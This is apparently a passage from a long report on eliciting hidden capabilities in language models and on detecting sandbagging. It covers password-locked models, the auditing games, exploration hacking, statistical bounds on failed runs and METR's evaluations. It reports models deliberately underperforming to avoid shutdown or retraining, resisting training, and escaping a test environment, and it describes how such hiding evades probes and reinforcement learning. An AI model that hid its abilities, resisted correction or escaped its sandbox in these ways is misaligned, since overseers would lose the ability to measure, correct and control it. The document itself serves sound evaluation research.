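These models also stand in for models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform, in evaluations. *Password-locked models*, an early post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives two reasons to study these stand-ins: to see how well evaluations work on models that "aren't trying", and to learn how well an organisation could hide what its models can do.

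### What demonstrations recover

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues locked models with about 7 billion parameters so that each gave strong answers when given a password and otherwise imitated a much weaker model, usually Pythia-1B. The main tasks were 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 competition mathematics problems, 3,726 faulty programs whose flaw the model had to explain, and 15,439 MMLU exam questions.

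On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information than a worked solution and is easier to memorise. With enough good demonstrations, scores came close to the ceiling on every task except explaining flaws. For that task, the researchers had used a form of reinforcement learning to produce the hidden behaviour, which was better than the reference explanations they used for elicitation.

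The recovery also spread beyond the training examples. Models trained on 512 demonstrations from one area or difficulty level of mathematics did as well across the whole subject as models trained on 512 drawn from all of it. Training on code unlocked mathematics, and vice versa, and transfer usually worked even when each area had its own password. On MMLU, transfer varied by subject. Demonstrations from areas that had not been locked recovered much less of the hidden ability.

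Poor demonstrations limited the locked models' performance, and adding more of them did not overcome this. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often fell far short of their own best performance. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens evaluations such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The same problem would arise with any model whose hidden skill exceeded that of the people writing the demonstrations.

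The researchers also tried reinforcement learning without demonstrations. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems, trained on its 64 best answers, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the ability at programming and explaining flaws. It did poorly on mathematics, because a model imitating Pythia-1B almost never solves a competition problem, which leaves few correct answers to reward. Adding medium-quality demonstrations often sped up reinforcement learning.

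### Locks that are harder to open

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues made password-locked models harder to unlock by training them again with circuit breaking, which pushes a model's internal representations away from their normal values when the password is absent. On multiple-choice questions, prompting could bring out the hidden ability of both the original and the circuit-broken models, but activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal signals as it runs, could not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning brought out the circuit-broken model's hidden ability. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators have the access to do it.

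More recent results on the same two kinds of lock are less clear-cut. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, compared several methods on locked versions of two Mistral models, one with only general pretraining (base) and one trained to follow instructions (instruct). The figures are accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs for methods that change the model.

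| Method | Password, base | Password, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Writing the start of the model's reply | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Random noise in the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
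| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

No method is best in every column. Five-shot prompting alone would have missed more than half of what the circuit-broken base model could do, and fine-tuning alone would have badly underestimated both password-locked models. Fine-tuning may have done poorly because it used few examples of a task with short answers, which is where the 2024 study also needed the most data. Its results were also erratic, with a spread of 17 points across five runs of full fine-tuning on the password-locked base model.

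The last row is Niyigaba and colleagues' own method, which trains only some of the model's attention heads, the small units inside each layer that pass information between parts of the text. They chose the heads that became less connected to their usual neighbours when the model was underperforming.

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, edited models' internal states without training. They compared a model's average internal state when it answered honestly and when it underperformed, then moved the underperforming state towards the honest one along a single direction at one layer. This worked in 28 of 33 runs on models that prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had made underperform, with a median recovery of 96%. It failed in all 15 runs on circuit-broken models, where the underperformance is spread over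 many layers.

However, the researchers had to run the model in its honest state to find the right direction, and an auditor who already knew how to do that would not need the edit. A side result more useful in practice was that feeding the model stored signals from a wrong password in the same format worked about as well as using those from the right one. The researchers proved that this is equivalent to putting the wrong password in the prompt. Locks made this way are evidently imprecise, so varying the context of a test may sometimes open one by accident.

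### A game of detection

In all these experiments, the researcher knows in advance that the model is hiding something. Taylor, Black and colleagues from AISI, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic withheld that information from the testers in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless given a password. A blue team had to identify those two, first without training the models and then with training allowed.

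| Model | What it was | Verdict without training | Verdict with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | Missed | Caught |
| Oak | Underperformed only on security challenges | Caught | Missed |
| Maple | Benign; sometimes switched languages | False alarm | Cleared |
| Baobab | Benign; overused double negatives | False alarm | False alarm |
| Yew | Benign; a small model padded to look larger | False alarm | False alarm |

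The blue team judged one of the five models correctly in the first phase, which took 160 person-hours, and two in the second, which took 80. Flipping a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. The team's correct judgment of Oak in the first phase was partly luck, because it was most suspicious of Oak's results on reasoning tasks where Oak was not underperforming. In the same phase, the team wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed.

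Reading transcripts failed because Cedar had learned to make the mistakes of a real weaker model. Prompting failed because it also raised benign models' scores, sometimes with prompts unrelated to the task. Expectations misled the team about Yew, which was a copy of the model they were using as a trusted reference. Yew's apparent size led them to expect more of it, so they found its ordinary errors suspicious.

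Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal signals, pointed to Cedar. But they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the team did not rely on them. Later work gives some support for that caution. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found that probes flagged 99% of examples from harmless fine-tuned models, and that a text-based detector fell from near-perfect to near-chance accuracy once the attacker adapted to it.

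Training was the most useful tool. The blue team fine-tuned a model on one correct solution from a stronger model, repeated many times. A single demonstration of the tested task fully restored the abilities of both sandbagging models, although the team ran out of time to try it on Oak's security challenges and learned this only after the game. Demonstrations of other tasks helped with Cedar but not with Oak, because Oak underperformed too narrowly. Training the models to stop refusing requests helped with neither.

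However, benign models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and so did the trusted reference model on some reasoning tasks. At tic-tac-toe, nearly every model rose to almost 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and the model only had to copy the winning moves. Some of the smaller gains may also be artefacts, because the team kept whichever stage of training gave the largest improvement on the evaluation itself, an error that a separate development set prevents.

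A rise in score after training is therefore weak evidence that a model was sandbagging. Suppose 5 of 100 models sandbag, and a test catches all 5 but also flags 20% of the other 95. It will flag 24 models, 19 of which are not sandbagging. M-Large's 16-point gain from fine-tuning is similarly weak evidence that it was sandbagging.

Estimating a capability is easier, because the evaluator does not need to know why the first score was low. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune on the tested task to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. But the score may then rise by more than the model was hiding. Oak gained about 35 points from one demonstration and only 13 from its password, a recovery of roughly 270%, so most of the gain from the demonstration must have come from something other than removing the password lock.

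### Two cheaper signals

A score well below chance on a forced-choice test can also be a sign that a model is hiding an ability. Guessing on 100 four-option questions produces a score of 14 or lower less than 1% of the time, so a model that scores that badly may be able to identify the correct answers and be avoiding them. Clinical psychologists use the same reasoning to detect patients who exaggerate memory problems. However, *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that small models told to underperform tend to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. The test misses these models when their scores stay near chance, as they can with this strategy.

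Evaluators can also add random noise to the weights, hoping to disrupt the underperformance before damaging the skill. After the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues found that noise improved scores by an average of 9% on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 4% where they were not. The effect is real but too small and inconsistent to show whether a particular model is sandbagging. On the Mistral models in the table above, noise lowered scores. A score of zero on multiple-choice questions suggests that the model no longer gave readable answers.

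### Models that resist reinforcement learning

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes $N$ attempts at a problem, and attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ has the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If every attempt fails, no attempt is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that avoided good answers consistently enough could therefore keep its ability hidden through the whole training run.

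In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, to write code that ran but was incorrect when the prompt contained signs of a safety evaluation. The model passed about 65% of tests normally and 20% when those signs were present. Reinforcement learning restored the ability of a weakly trained version, but a strongly trained version barely improved. In a biology test with a search tool, the model trained to hide its ability got worse on questions labelled as an evaluation, even though training rewarded accuracy, and improved on questions without the label.

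These results are less favourable to reinforcement learning than the 2024 results. The earlier models imitated a weak model that was not underperforming on purpose and sometimes succeeded by chance, whereas Jang and colleagues trained theirs to follow a deliberate strategy. Training a model to underperform had a more lasting effect than telling it to. On a task of writing code for graphics chips, a model that had only been told to underperform recovered within 100 training steps, but a model trained to underperform continued to do so for more than 500.

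Supervised fine-tuning still worked, because it supplies the good answers that the model avoids. The strongly locked programming model recovered fully after about 100 steps on solutions written by Qwen3-4B, a smaller model. The researchers had kept only high-quality solutions, which probably explains why a weaker teacher was enough here when Llama 7B's unfiltered answers were not. An evaluator who sees no improvement from reinforcement learning should try supervised fine-tuning before concluding that the model lacks the ability. OpenAI tried both on gpt-oss, so hidden ability is a less likely explanation for that model's small gains in security.

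Even supervised training can fail to recover a hidden ability. Soopal and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 50 correct solutions to mathematics problems, but its score in the condition where it underperformed fell from 4% to 1%. The examples did not contain the text that triggered the underperformance, so the training may have only reinforced good performance where the model already performed well. Demonstrations should use the same prompts, tools and format as the test.

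### How well the imitation matches

Password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms without being trained to. Researchers usually add the lock with a small amount of training at the end, and further training may remove it just as easily. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on models with only 18 million parameters that learned to compute simple functions. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as those locked afterwards. This difference is modest, but it could be different in larger models.

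The hidden skill in these experiments is also unusually easy to elicit, because the researchers have just trained the model to display it when the password appears. A naturally hidden skill might have had no such practice. A password-locked model also follows a fixed rule, while a model that underperforms strategically could detect an elicitation attempt and adapt. It might do well in training to avoid being changed, then underperform again on tasks where its performance seemed impossible to check.

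In other ways the artificial models may be harder to catch, because they have already been trained when and how to underperform. A model acting on its own would have to work out which tasks to fail and by how much, and it might do so in a chain of thought that evaluators can read. Jang and colleagues' models did write out their plans, and monitors caught them reliably. Such monitoring may become less effective as models become able to solve harder problems without written reasoning. Taylor and colleagues add that a model that understands it is deceiving someone may give probes a clearer signal than one that has only learned to imitate a weaker model.

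The evidence from locked models is thus more useful for rejecting elicitation methods than for approving them. If prompting cannot recover an ability that researchers put behind a simple lock, it deserves little trust against a model that actively hides one. Success with fine-tuning on a locked model is encouraging, but fine-tuning might still fail on a model that hides abilities in a way researchers did not design.

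### Do released models hold back?

Developers cause some of the shortfalls in released models. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 described safeguards that made the model less effective at helping to develop frontier language models. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, objected that users could not tell when the safeguards were affecting responses. Two days later, Anthropic's changelog referred to these as the initial version of the safeguards, since revised.

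Other safeguards complicated independent tests of the same model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's own apps passed flagged prompts to Claude Opus 4.8, which answered instead of Fable. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so an evaluator who didn't search the logs could mistake Opus's answers for Fable's. Both cases can affect a score the same way sandbagging does, but neither is sandbagging, because the model did not choose to underperform.

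Jang and colleagues tested whether released models would choose to underperform. They gave the models dangerous-biology questions and told them that showing high ability would lead to shutdown or retraining. When the prompt also explained how to underperform, accuracy fell by up to 58 points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and about 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With much less prompting, most answers were honest, but some models still underperformed deliberately, by refusing or knowingly giving wrong answers to avoid revealing harmful information.

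In a second experiment, 12 models could learn about their situation by reading files. A language model judged that they tried to avoid being changed by training in 17.9% of runs when the files gave the least information and 23.3% when they gave the most. With 240 runs in each condition, that difference could easily be due to chance. Many models reasoned about the situation without acting on it. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models can reason about resisting training but lack a natural tendency to do it. The 17.9% rate seems to conflict with this conclusion, although even the sparsest files included information about the models' training. The audit also predates Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so it is weak evidence about models of that strength.

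A sandbagging model would first have to recognise that it is being tested. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that frontier models can recognise evaluations, behave differently in them, and adjust their performance to resemble a weaker system. But a model that recognises a test does not necessarily hold back. It might instead refuse more, try harder or look for a shortcut.

*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a way to test for sandbagging without knowing the model's full ability. Researchers give the model ordinary data-analysis questions and tell it that they measure its capacity to sabotage research. They then strengthen its belief in this claim by training it further on made-up documents. If the score falls only when the model believes the claim, that is evidence of a tendency to sandbag. The researchers would still have to check that the extra training had not damaged the skill.

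Much of the misbehaviour that evaluators have seen raises scores. Models have exploited faulty graders, and Tan and colleagues recount how OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. According to one analysis, the models were pursuing a higher score. This pattern is some reason to doubt that sandbagging is common today, since training mostly rewards success. It is less reassuring about the few dangerous tasks where a model might have learned that success is unwelcome.

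Developers' assessments of their own models have become slightly less confident. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. In its later report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Those incidents make it harder to assume that a model under test is doing what its evaluators asked, though they are not evidence of sandbagging.

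## Arguing that a system cannot do a task

Developers sometimes justify releasing a model by arguing that it cannot do a particular dangerous task. Failed runs can never prove this, because $E$ always contains recipes that nobody tried. They can support it if five premises hold:

1. The evaluators tried the strongest methods available to the people the claim is about.
2. The remaining failures are real, with no easy and general fix.
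3. A larger budget would not help.
4. The test tasks are no harder than the task at issue.
5. A margin covers better methods that people may find later.

Let $u$ be the upper end of a 95% interval for the best score, $m$ the margin, and $T$ the score at which the model would be dangerous. The first four premises justify treating $u$ as an estimate of today's ceiling, and the conclusion then requires

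$$u + m < T$$

Suppose M-Large attacks ten programs that use address randomisation, a defence that loads a program at an unpredictable place in memory. It attacks each program six times and fails all 60 times. The developer concludes that M-Large cannot defeat address randomisation.

### How the argument breaks

The developer may have used a poor scaffold. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of public scaffolds running the same model on 89 command-line tasks. The pass rate ranged from about 20% to 80%, so a developer who tried only the worst scaffold would have measured about a quarter of the pass rate the model reached with the best.

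Some of the failures may be spurious. If the debugger crashed in 15 of the 60 runs, only the other 45 are evidence about M-Large's ability. If the crashes all happened on the same three programs, the developer has hardly tested M-Large on those programs.

The premise about budget is unusually hard to check when a model never succeeds, because the success rate is zero at every budget tested, whether the task is impossible for the model or needs twice as many tokens as the limit allows. The developer needs other evidence, such as partial progress. More tokens might well help if M-Large discovers a leaked memory address late in many runs, since that is a common first step in defeating address randomisation. They probably won't help if it spends the last 3 million tokens repeating the same failed idea.

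The fourth premise may be false if the ten programs have extra defences that real targets lack, because M-Large could then fail all ten and still break into the real ones. Easier tests are safer for this purpose, because failing an easy version is evidence that the model would fail the hard one. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a 2024 post on AI companies' testing, recommends easy tests as an early warning when a model is far from dangerous. The developer has to know how scores on the easy and hard tests are related, and should set the warning level lower if the relationship is unpredictable.

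Without a margin, the claim covers only the methods that existed on the day of the test. M-Large may be unable to defeat address randomisation in November but able to in March, with the same weights and a scaffold published in between.

### What sixty failures rule out

If a model has a probability $p$ of succeeding in each independent run, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

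$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 60 runs, the exact upper bound is 4.9%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the success rate under these conditions is no more than about 5%.

This is weaker than it sounds if an attacker can keep trying. With a success rate of 4.9%, the attacker has a more than 50% chance of succeeding within 14 attempts and a 99% chance within 100. To keep the chance of success within 100 attempts below 5%, the success rate per attempt must be below about 0.05%. Showing that at 95% confidence takes roughly 5,840 runs without a success.

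The 60 runs are also less informative than 60 runs on different programs, because M-Large attacked the same ten programs six times each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If M-Large could likewise always exploit some programs and never exploit others, repeated runs would add nothing. The effective sample size would be ten, and the upper bound on the share of similar programs that M-Large could exploit would be 26%.

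Running a model many times with one recipe does not put a limit on what another recipe could achieve. Riegler and colleagues tested a model with 1.2 billion parameters on a target with nine planted security flaws. The model triggered none of them on its own, but a full pipeline built around it found all nine. If the flaws count as independent trials, zero out of nine gives an upper bound of 28% on the success rate. That bound was correct for the model on its own but would have been badly wrong for what someone could build with it. Much of the pipeline's success came from hand-written attack examples and pattern matching, so the result is poor evidence that the model had a hidden skill.

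### Bounding people and bounding the model

Joshua Clymer's *When does capability elicitation bound risk* (2025) separates two questions that evaluators often combine. One is how much capability a person could draw out of the model by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. The other is whether the model itself might do better in real use than in the test, because real use brings out behaviour that the test did not.

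The first question is mostly about labour and skill. The developer hires a red team, a group that plays the attackers, and argues that the team is at least as capable as real attackers. In Clymer's example, 100 full-time contractors probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might misuse the model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. If other people publish better scaffolds, the contractors can use them too.

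*Model evals for dangerous capabilities* points to a weakness in this comparison. Users have far more time in total than any red team and can use methods that appear after the test. Clymer limits his argument to deployments where the model and its surroundings stay fixed, so developers still have to repeat the test as methods improve.

Even a perfect red team might not answer the second question. If M-Large recognises the ten programs as a test and deliberately fails, better prompts and larger budgets could leave its score at zero, even though it would exploit a similar program in real use. The developer then has to argue either that M-Large is unlikely to fail deliberately or that training would have removed the behaviour.

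### Evidence that a model is not holding back

Clymer lists three kinds of evidence that a model is not sandbagging: it cannot work out how to sandbag, its scores fit the trend from earlier models, and its scores fall as usual when problems get harder. He also describes a dilemma for a model hiding an ability. If it underperforms on only a few tasks, the dip in its scores may stand out, but underperforming on many means working against all the engineers who are training it to do better.

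Clymer thought that the models of early 2025 were not capable enough to sandbag in a targeted way. Later experiments have weakened all three kinds of evidence. Jang and colleagues induced released models to underperform on purpose, and expectations about scores misled the testers in AISI's auditing game, so an ordinary pattern of scores is now modest evidence at best.

### When training removes underperformance

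If the developer cannot rule out sandbagging, Clymer proposes training the model on the dangerous task and then testing it. He breaks the case for this into steps, each of which can fail.

First, a model that would underperform on the test tasks must also underperform on the training tasks, or training has nothing to correct. Random assignment seems to guarantee this only when there are many tasks. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five, and the model holds back only on the one about colluding with other models. There is a 50% chance that this task is in the test set and so is not used in training. Oak, a model in AISI's auditing game, similarly held back only on security challenges.

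Supervised training has a further problem on long tasks. During training, the model predicts the next token of text that someone else wrote, while in the test it continues its own text. A model that can distinguish the two might imitate good work in training and still underperform in the test. Clymer suggests inserting human corrections into the model's own text at irregular points, so that the model cannot predict whether the next words will be its own or a human's.

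Second, training must penalise underperformance. A test suite can do this for a buffer exploit, because a failed exploit earns no reward. Penalising underperformance is harder when people grade the work, because they may not notice that a research plan is worse than one the model could have written.

Third, the penalty must change the behaviour. Clymer thinks it often will, because "do not underperform" is a simple rule that a model should learn from few examples, just as a few are enough to remove refusals. The locked models that recovered after a single demonstration are evidence for this view. But if a model holds back on one task in a thousand, correcting it barely changes the average loss, so training may leave the behaviour in place. This matters if success at any one of those thousand tasks would be dangerous.

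Reinforcement learning can also fail to reveal a capability, because a model can avoid trying the strategy that would earn a reward. Clymer proposes that a person suggest a strategy and check that the model follows it. If the results still look suspiciously poor, people write better actions themselves and train the model on them. Jang and colleagues later succeeded with supervised training, which supports this last step.

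### Where human demonstrations fall short

People can only demonstrate a task as well as they can do it themselves, though they can do better by taking more time. A person can spend a week preparing an example of something an AI agent does in five minutes. A model that could do the task far better than people would still learn from their demonstrations to do it at the human level, and the developer might mistake that level for the best the model can do.

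Imitating people can also hurt a model's performance, even when they are as skilled as it is. Clymer notes that AI agents working on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. An agent that learned to work like the experts would check less often and might do worse. Similarly, M-Large could try three hundred exploits, so demonstrations from a security specialist who reasons carefully about memory and tries three might be a poor guide for it.

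Some skills may be impossible to elicit with demonstrations. If a future model could learn a job over a month by updating its internal state, developers might have no practical way to train that ability directly, and so no way to ensure that the model displays it.

### Objections to the analysis

Clymer himself raises several objections. Researchers can test elicitation only on abilities they already know how to bring out, so the abilities that matter most go untested. Models trained to underperform may differ from a model that learned to underperform on its own. A model might hide its ability to interfere with training, so testing for that ability would also require elicitation.

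He replies that, by his argument, the cause of the underperformance should matter little. If elicitation works on a few very different examples, that supports the theory and makes it less important to imitate natural sandbagging exactly. The evidence so far is mixed. On Niyigaba and colleagues' Mistral models, how well a method worked depended heavily on the kind of lock.

The analysis also doesn't establish how confident a developer should be in the conclusion. Each step could fail, and nobody has measured how likely that is for a current model. If a developer were 90% confident in each of the three steps, and the steps were independent, it would be only 73% confident in the conclusion. Clymer calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question", and he accepts that companies may use simpler approximations for now if they explain them clearly.

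### How large a margin

Estimates of the margin usually start from a 2023 study by Davidson, Denain and colleagues, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The study estimated the compute-equivalent gain of published improvements such as better prompts, tools and scaffolds, which is the factor by which the developer would have had to increase training compute to raise the score by the same amount. Most of the gains were more than fivefold, and some were more than twentyfold.

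To turn such a gain $G$ into points on a test, an evaluator needs to know how quickly scores rise with training compute. If they rise by $s$ points for each tenfold increase, then

$$m = s \log_{10} G$$

Suppose M-Large has an upper bound of 40% on some test, a score of 60% would be dangerous, and scores rise by 20 points per tenfold increase. A fivefold gain adds 14 points, which raises the estimated upper bound to 54%. A twentyfold gain adds 26 points, which raises it to 66%. The claim that M-Large is not dangerous therefore holds at the low end of the 2023 range but fails at the high end.

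The formula has two weaknesses. First, the range describes single techniques, and people can combine them. Two techniques that each give a factor of 5 would give 25 together if they were independent, but a planning prompt and a planning scaffold may mostly do the same thing. Second, $s$ is hard to estimate for a model that scores zero, as M-Large did on the ten programs, because scores on a hard task can stay at zero over a large increase in compute and then rise steeply.

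Some developers have expressed margins directly in terms of compute. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in "effective compute", which also counts improvements in algorithms, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. A related paper from the company proposed a warning level at which a model would probably be within a sixfold increase of a dangerous ability. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* argues that a model at the warning level should instead almost certainly be more than a sixfold increase away, because otherwise a later model could become dangerous before the next test. A new technique equivalent to a 20-fold increase in effective compute would use up a sixfold margin without any new training run.

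How long the margin must last depends on who has the weights. A company that keeps them on its own servers needs a margin that lasts until its next round of tests, but if anyone can download them, the margin has to cover every later method. In late 2024, when reasoning models were new, a reader of the same post pointed out that a developer who tested an open model without reasoning training would greatly underestimate what it could do once other people had worked out how to add that training.

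### Can evaluators predict the gains?

Researchers disagree about whether a margin can be more than a guess. Optimists expect gains from elicitation to follow regularities like those that relate a model's performance to its training compute. With enough data, they could forecast what a well-funded group would get from today's model in, say, four years with a million dollars. They would then treat the model as dangerous if the upper end of the forecast crossed a threshold. Sceptics doubt that the gains follow any such law, and think that one new method could make a model far more capable than any earlier test suggested.

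If elicitation adds roughly the same amount to every model, an evaluator can measure the gain on last year's model and apply it to this year's. Thorough testers should also rarely find a scaffold that doubles a score. But if the gain varies widely between models, measuring it on one model is a poor guide to the next.

The evidence is mixed on whether better scaffolds would raise scores much further. METR found no significant advantage for commercial scaffolds over its own, which suggests that thorough testers were already near the limit of that kind of method. Yet a planner-then-executor scaffold raised Gemini's score on GAIA and lowered Haiku's, and Pimpale and colleagues greatly underestimated what simple scaffolds would achieve within a year. The range from 20% to 80% in the comparison that Riegler and colleagues cite is weaker evidence for the sceptics than it looks, because it includes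 bad scaffolds as well as good ones and so shows how much a poor choice lowers performance. The relevant figure for the margin is how far next year's best method will outperform this year's.

Evaluators could measure that directly by keeping an old model available and testing it each year with the newest methods. The gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified is a poor substitute, because it reflects both progress over time and differences in effort. Until there are many of these yearly tests, evaluators can defend a wide margin more easily than a precise one.

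### METR and o1

METR evaluated early versions of OpenAI's o1 in 2024. After about ten days with the models, it said that it could not confidently put an upper bound on what they could do, because they reasoned and planned impressively, a small amount of work on the scaffold had raised their scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable.

Two of the five premises did not hold. METR had not finished looking for the best methods, since each improvement was still raising the score, and it could not say that the remaining failures reflected real limits of the model. More runs with the same scaffold would have reduced the statistical error in the score, but METR already believed that score was too low.

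The case also shows that elicitation takes time. METR now says that a time-horizon evaluation normally takes at least one to two weeks, although its roughly 1,000 runs should in theory take about a day. The team first has to learn how a model behaves, choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. The o1 models were among the first reasoning models, so methods that suited earlier models were a poor starting point. If evaluators need weeks to learn how to test each new kind of model, their warnings may come too late to inform decisions about its release.

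### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles grew. The models also began to reason less as they approached that point, although they had tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. The paper interpreted these results as a fundamental limit on the models' reasoning.

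One reply, by Alex Lawsen with Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author, objected to how the researchers had tested the models. Solving the puzzle with $N$ disks takes at least $2^N - 1$ moves, and the models had to write out every one. With 15 disks that is 32,767 moves, which at about ten tokens each would take over 300,000 tokens, several times the limit of 64,000. In some answers, the model stopped early and wrote that the pattern continued. Lawsen's reply also showed that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the models could not have passed them. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves, models could write one.

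The output limit does not explain all the failures. The ten-disk solution has 1,023 moves and would fit easily, yet accuracy had already collapsed by about that size. One of the models also failed river-crossing puzzles that need only 11 moves. Small errors better explain the failures on longer answers. If a model makes each move correctly 99.5% of the time, it will complete all 1,023 moves without a mistake in only 0.6% of attempts. That is a real weakness in carrying out a long procedure by hand, but it doesn't show that the model cannot work out the procedure.

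In another reply, *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, Song, Yue and Zhang gave reasoning models a Python interpreter and a scratchpad, and the models did better on the same puzzles. Whether this refutes Apple's claim depends on what the claim was about. An evaluator can reasonably forbid tools when testing what a model computes unaided, but not when testing which problems it can solve for a user.

The broad claim does not satisfy several of the premises. The researchers did not try tools, counted impossible puzzles as failures, and set a limit that ruled out the longest answers. They also tested reasoning ability using a task that requires hundreds of steps without a mistake, which is arguably harder than the task at issue. The results still support the narrower claim that these models could not reliably write out long solutions without tools in 2025.

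### Why ceilings became harder to measure

To claim that a model cannot do some kind of work, an evaluator needs tasks that the model fails, and those are running out. METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes people $t$ hours is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model solves 80% of the 8-hour tasks and the test has nothing longer. If $\beta$ is 2, its horizon is 16 hours, and if $\beta$ is 1, it is 32 hours. Shorter tasks help to determine $\beta$, but a model that solves nearly all of them leaves few failures to learn from.

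*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal essay by a METR researcher, gives Claude Opus 4.6 as an example. The model had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, with an upper confidence limit of 60 hours. In May 2026, METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Harder tests are expensive. The essay estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks. It predicts that by mid-2027, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities if progress continues at the same rate.

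Opus 4.6 also reached the top of the tests that Anthropic had used to rule out its next risk level for earlier models. So Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and they said no. Their answers draw on daily experience that no benchmark captures. But they were judging their employer's product, and they could not know what the model could do with untried methods.

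Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, November 2026) that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did less well at those than at coding. They were weak at designing evaluations that METR's staff would find useful, and worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

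Unlike scores on a saturated benchmark, these results show what work models still do badly. But the new tasks are harder to use to support a claim that a model cannot do something. People have to grade some of the work, and graders can disagree. It is also hard to collect thousands of runs, and reinforcement learning, one of the strongest methods of elicitation, is harder to apply when no program can check the answer.

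A task's length is defined by how long it takes humans, and those times are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for this. If the human times were all too long or too short by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 16-hour horizon could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much better established than a ceiling on what any single model can do.

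METR's most recent claims are modest. In its November summary on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) said it was "uncertain" but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. It judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on one task about training a small language model quickly and on statements from Anthropic and its researchers. For a fuller picture, METR referred readers to a later assessment that used much more of Anthropic's internal information. Claims about what a model cannot do now depend less on test scores alone and more on the information its developer shares with outsiders.

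### What companies and regulators require

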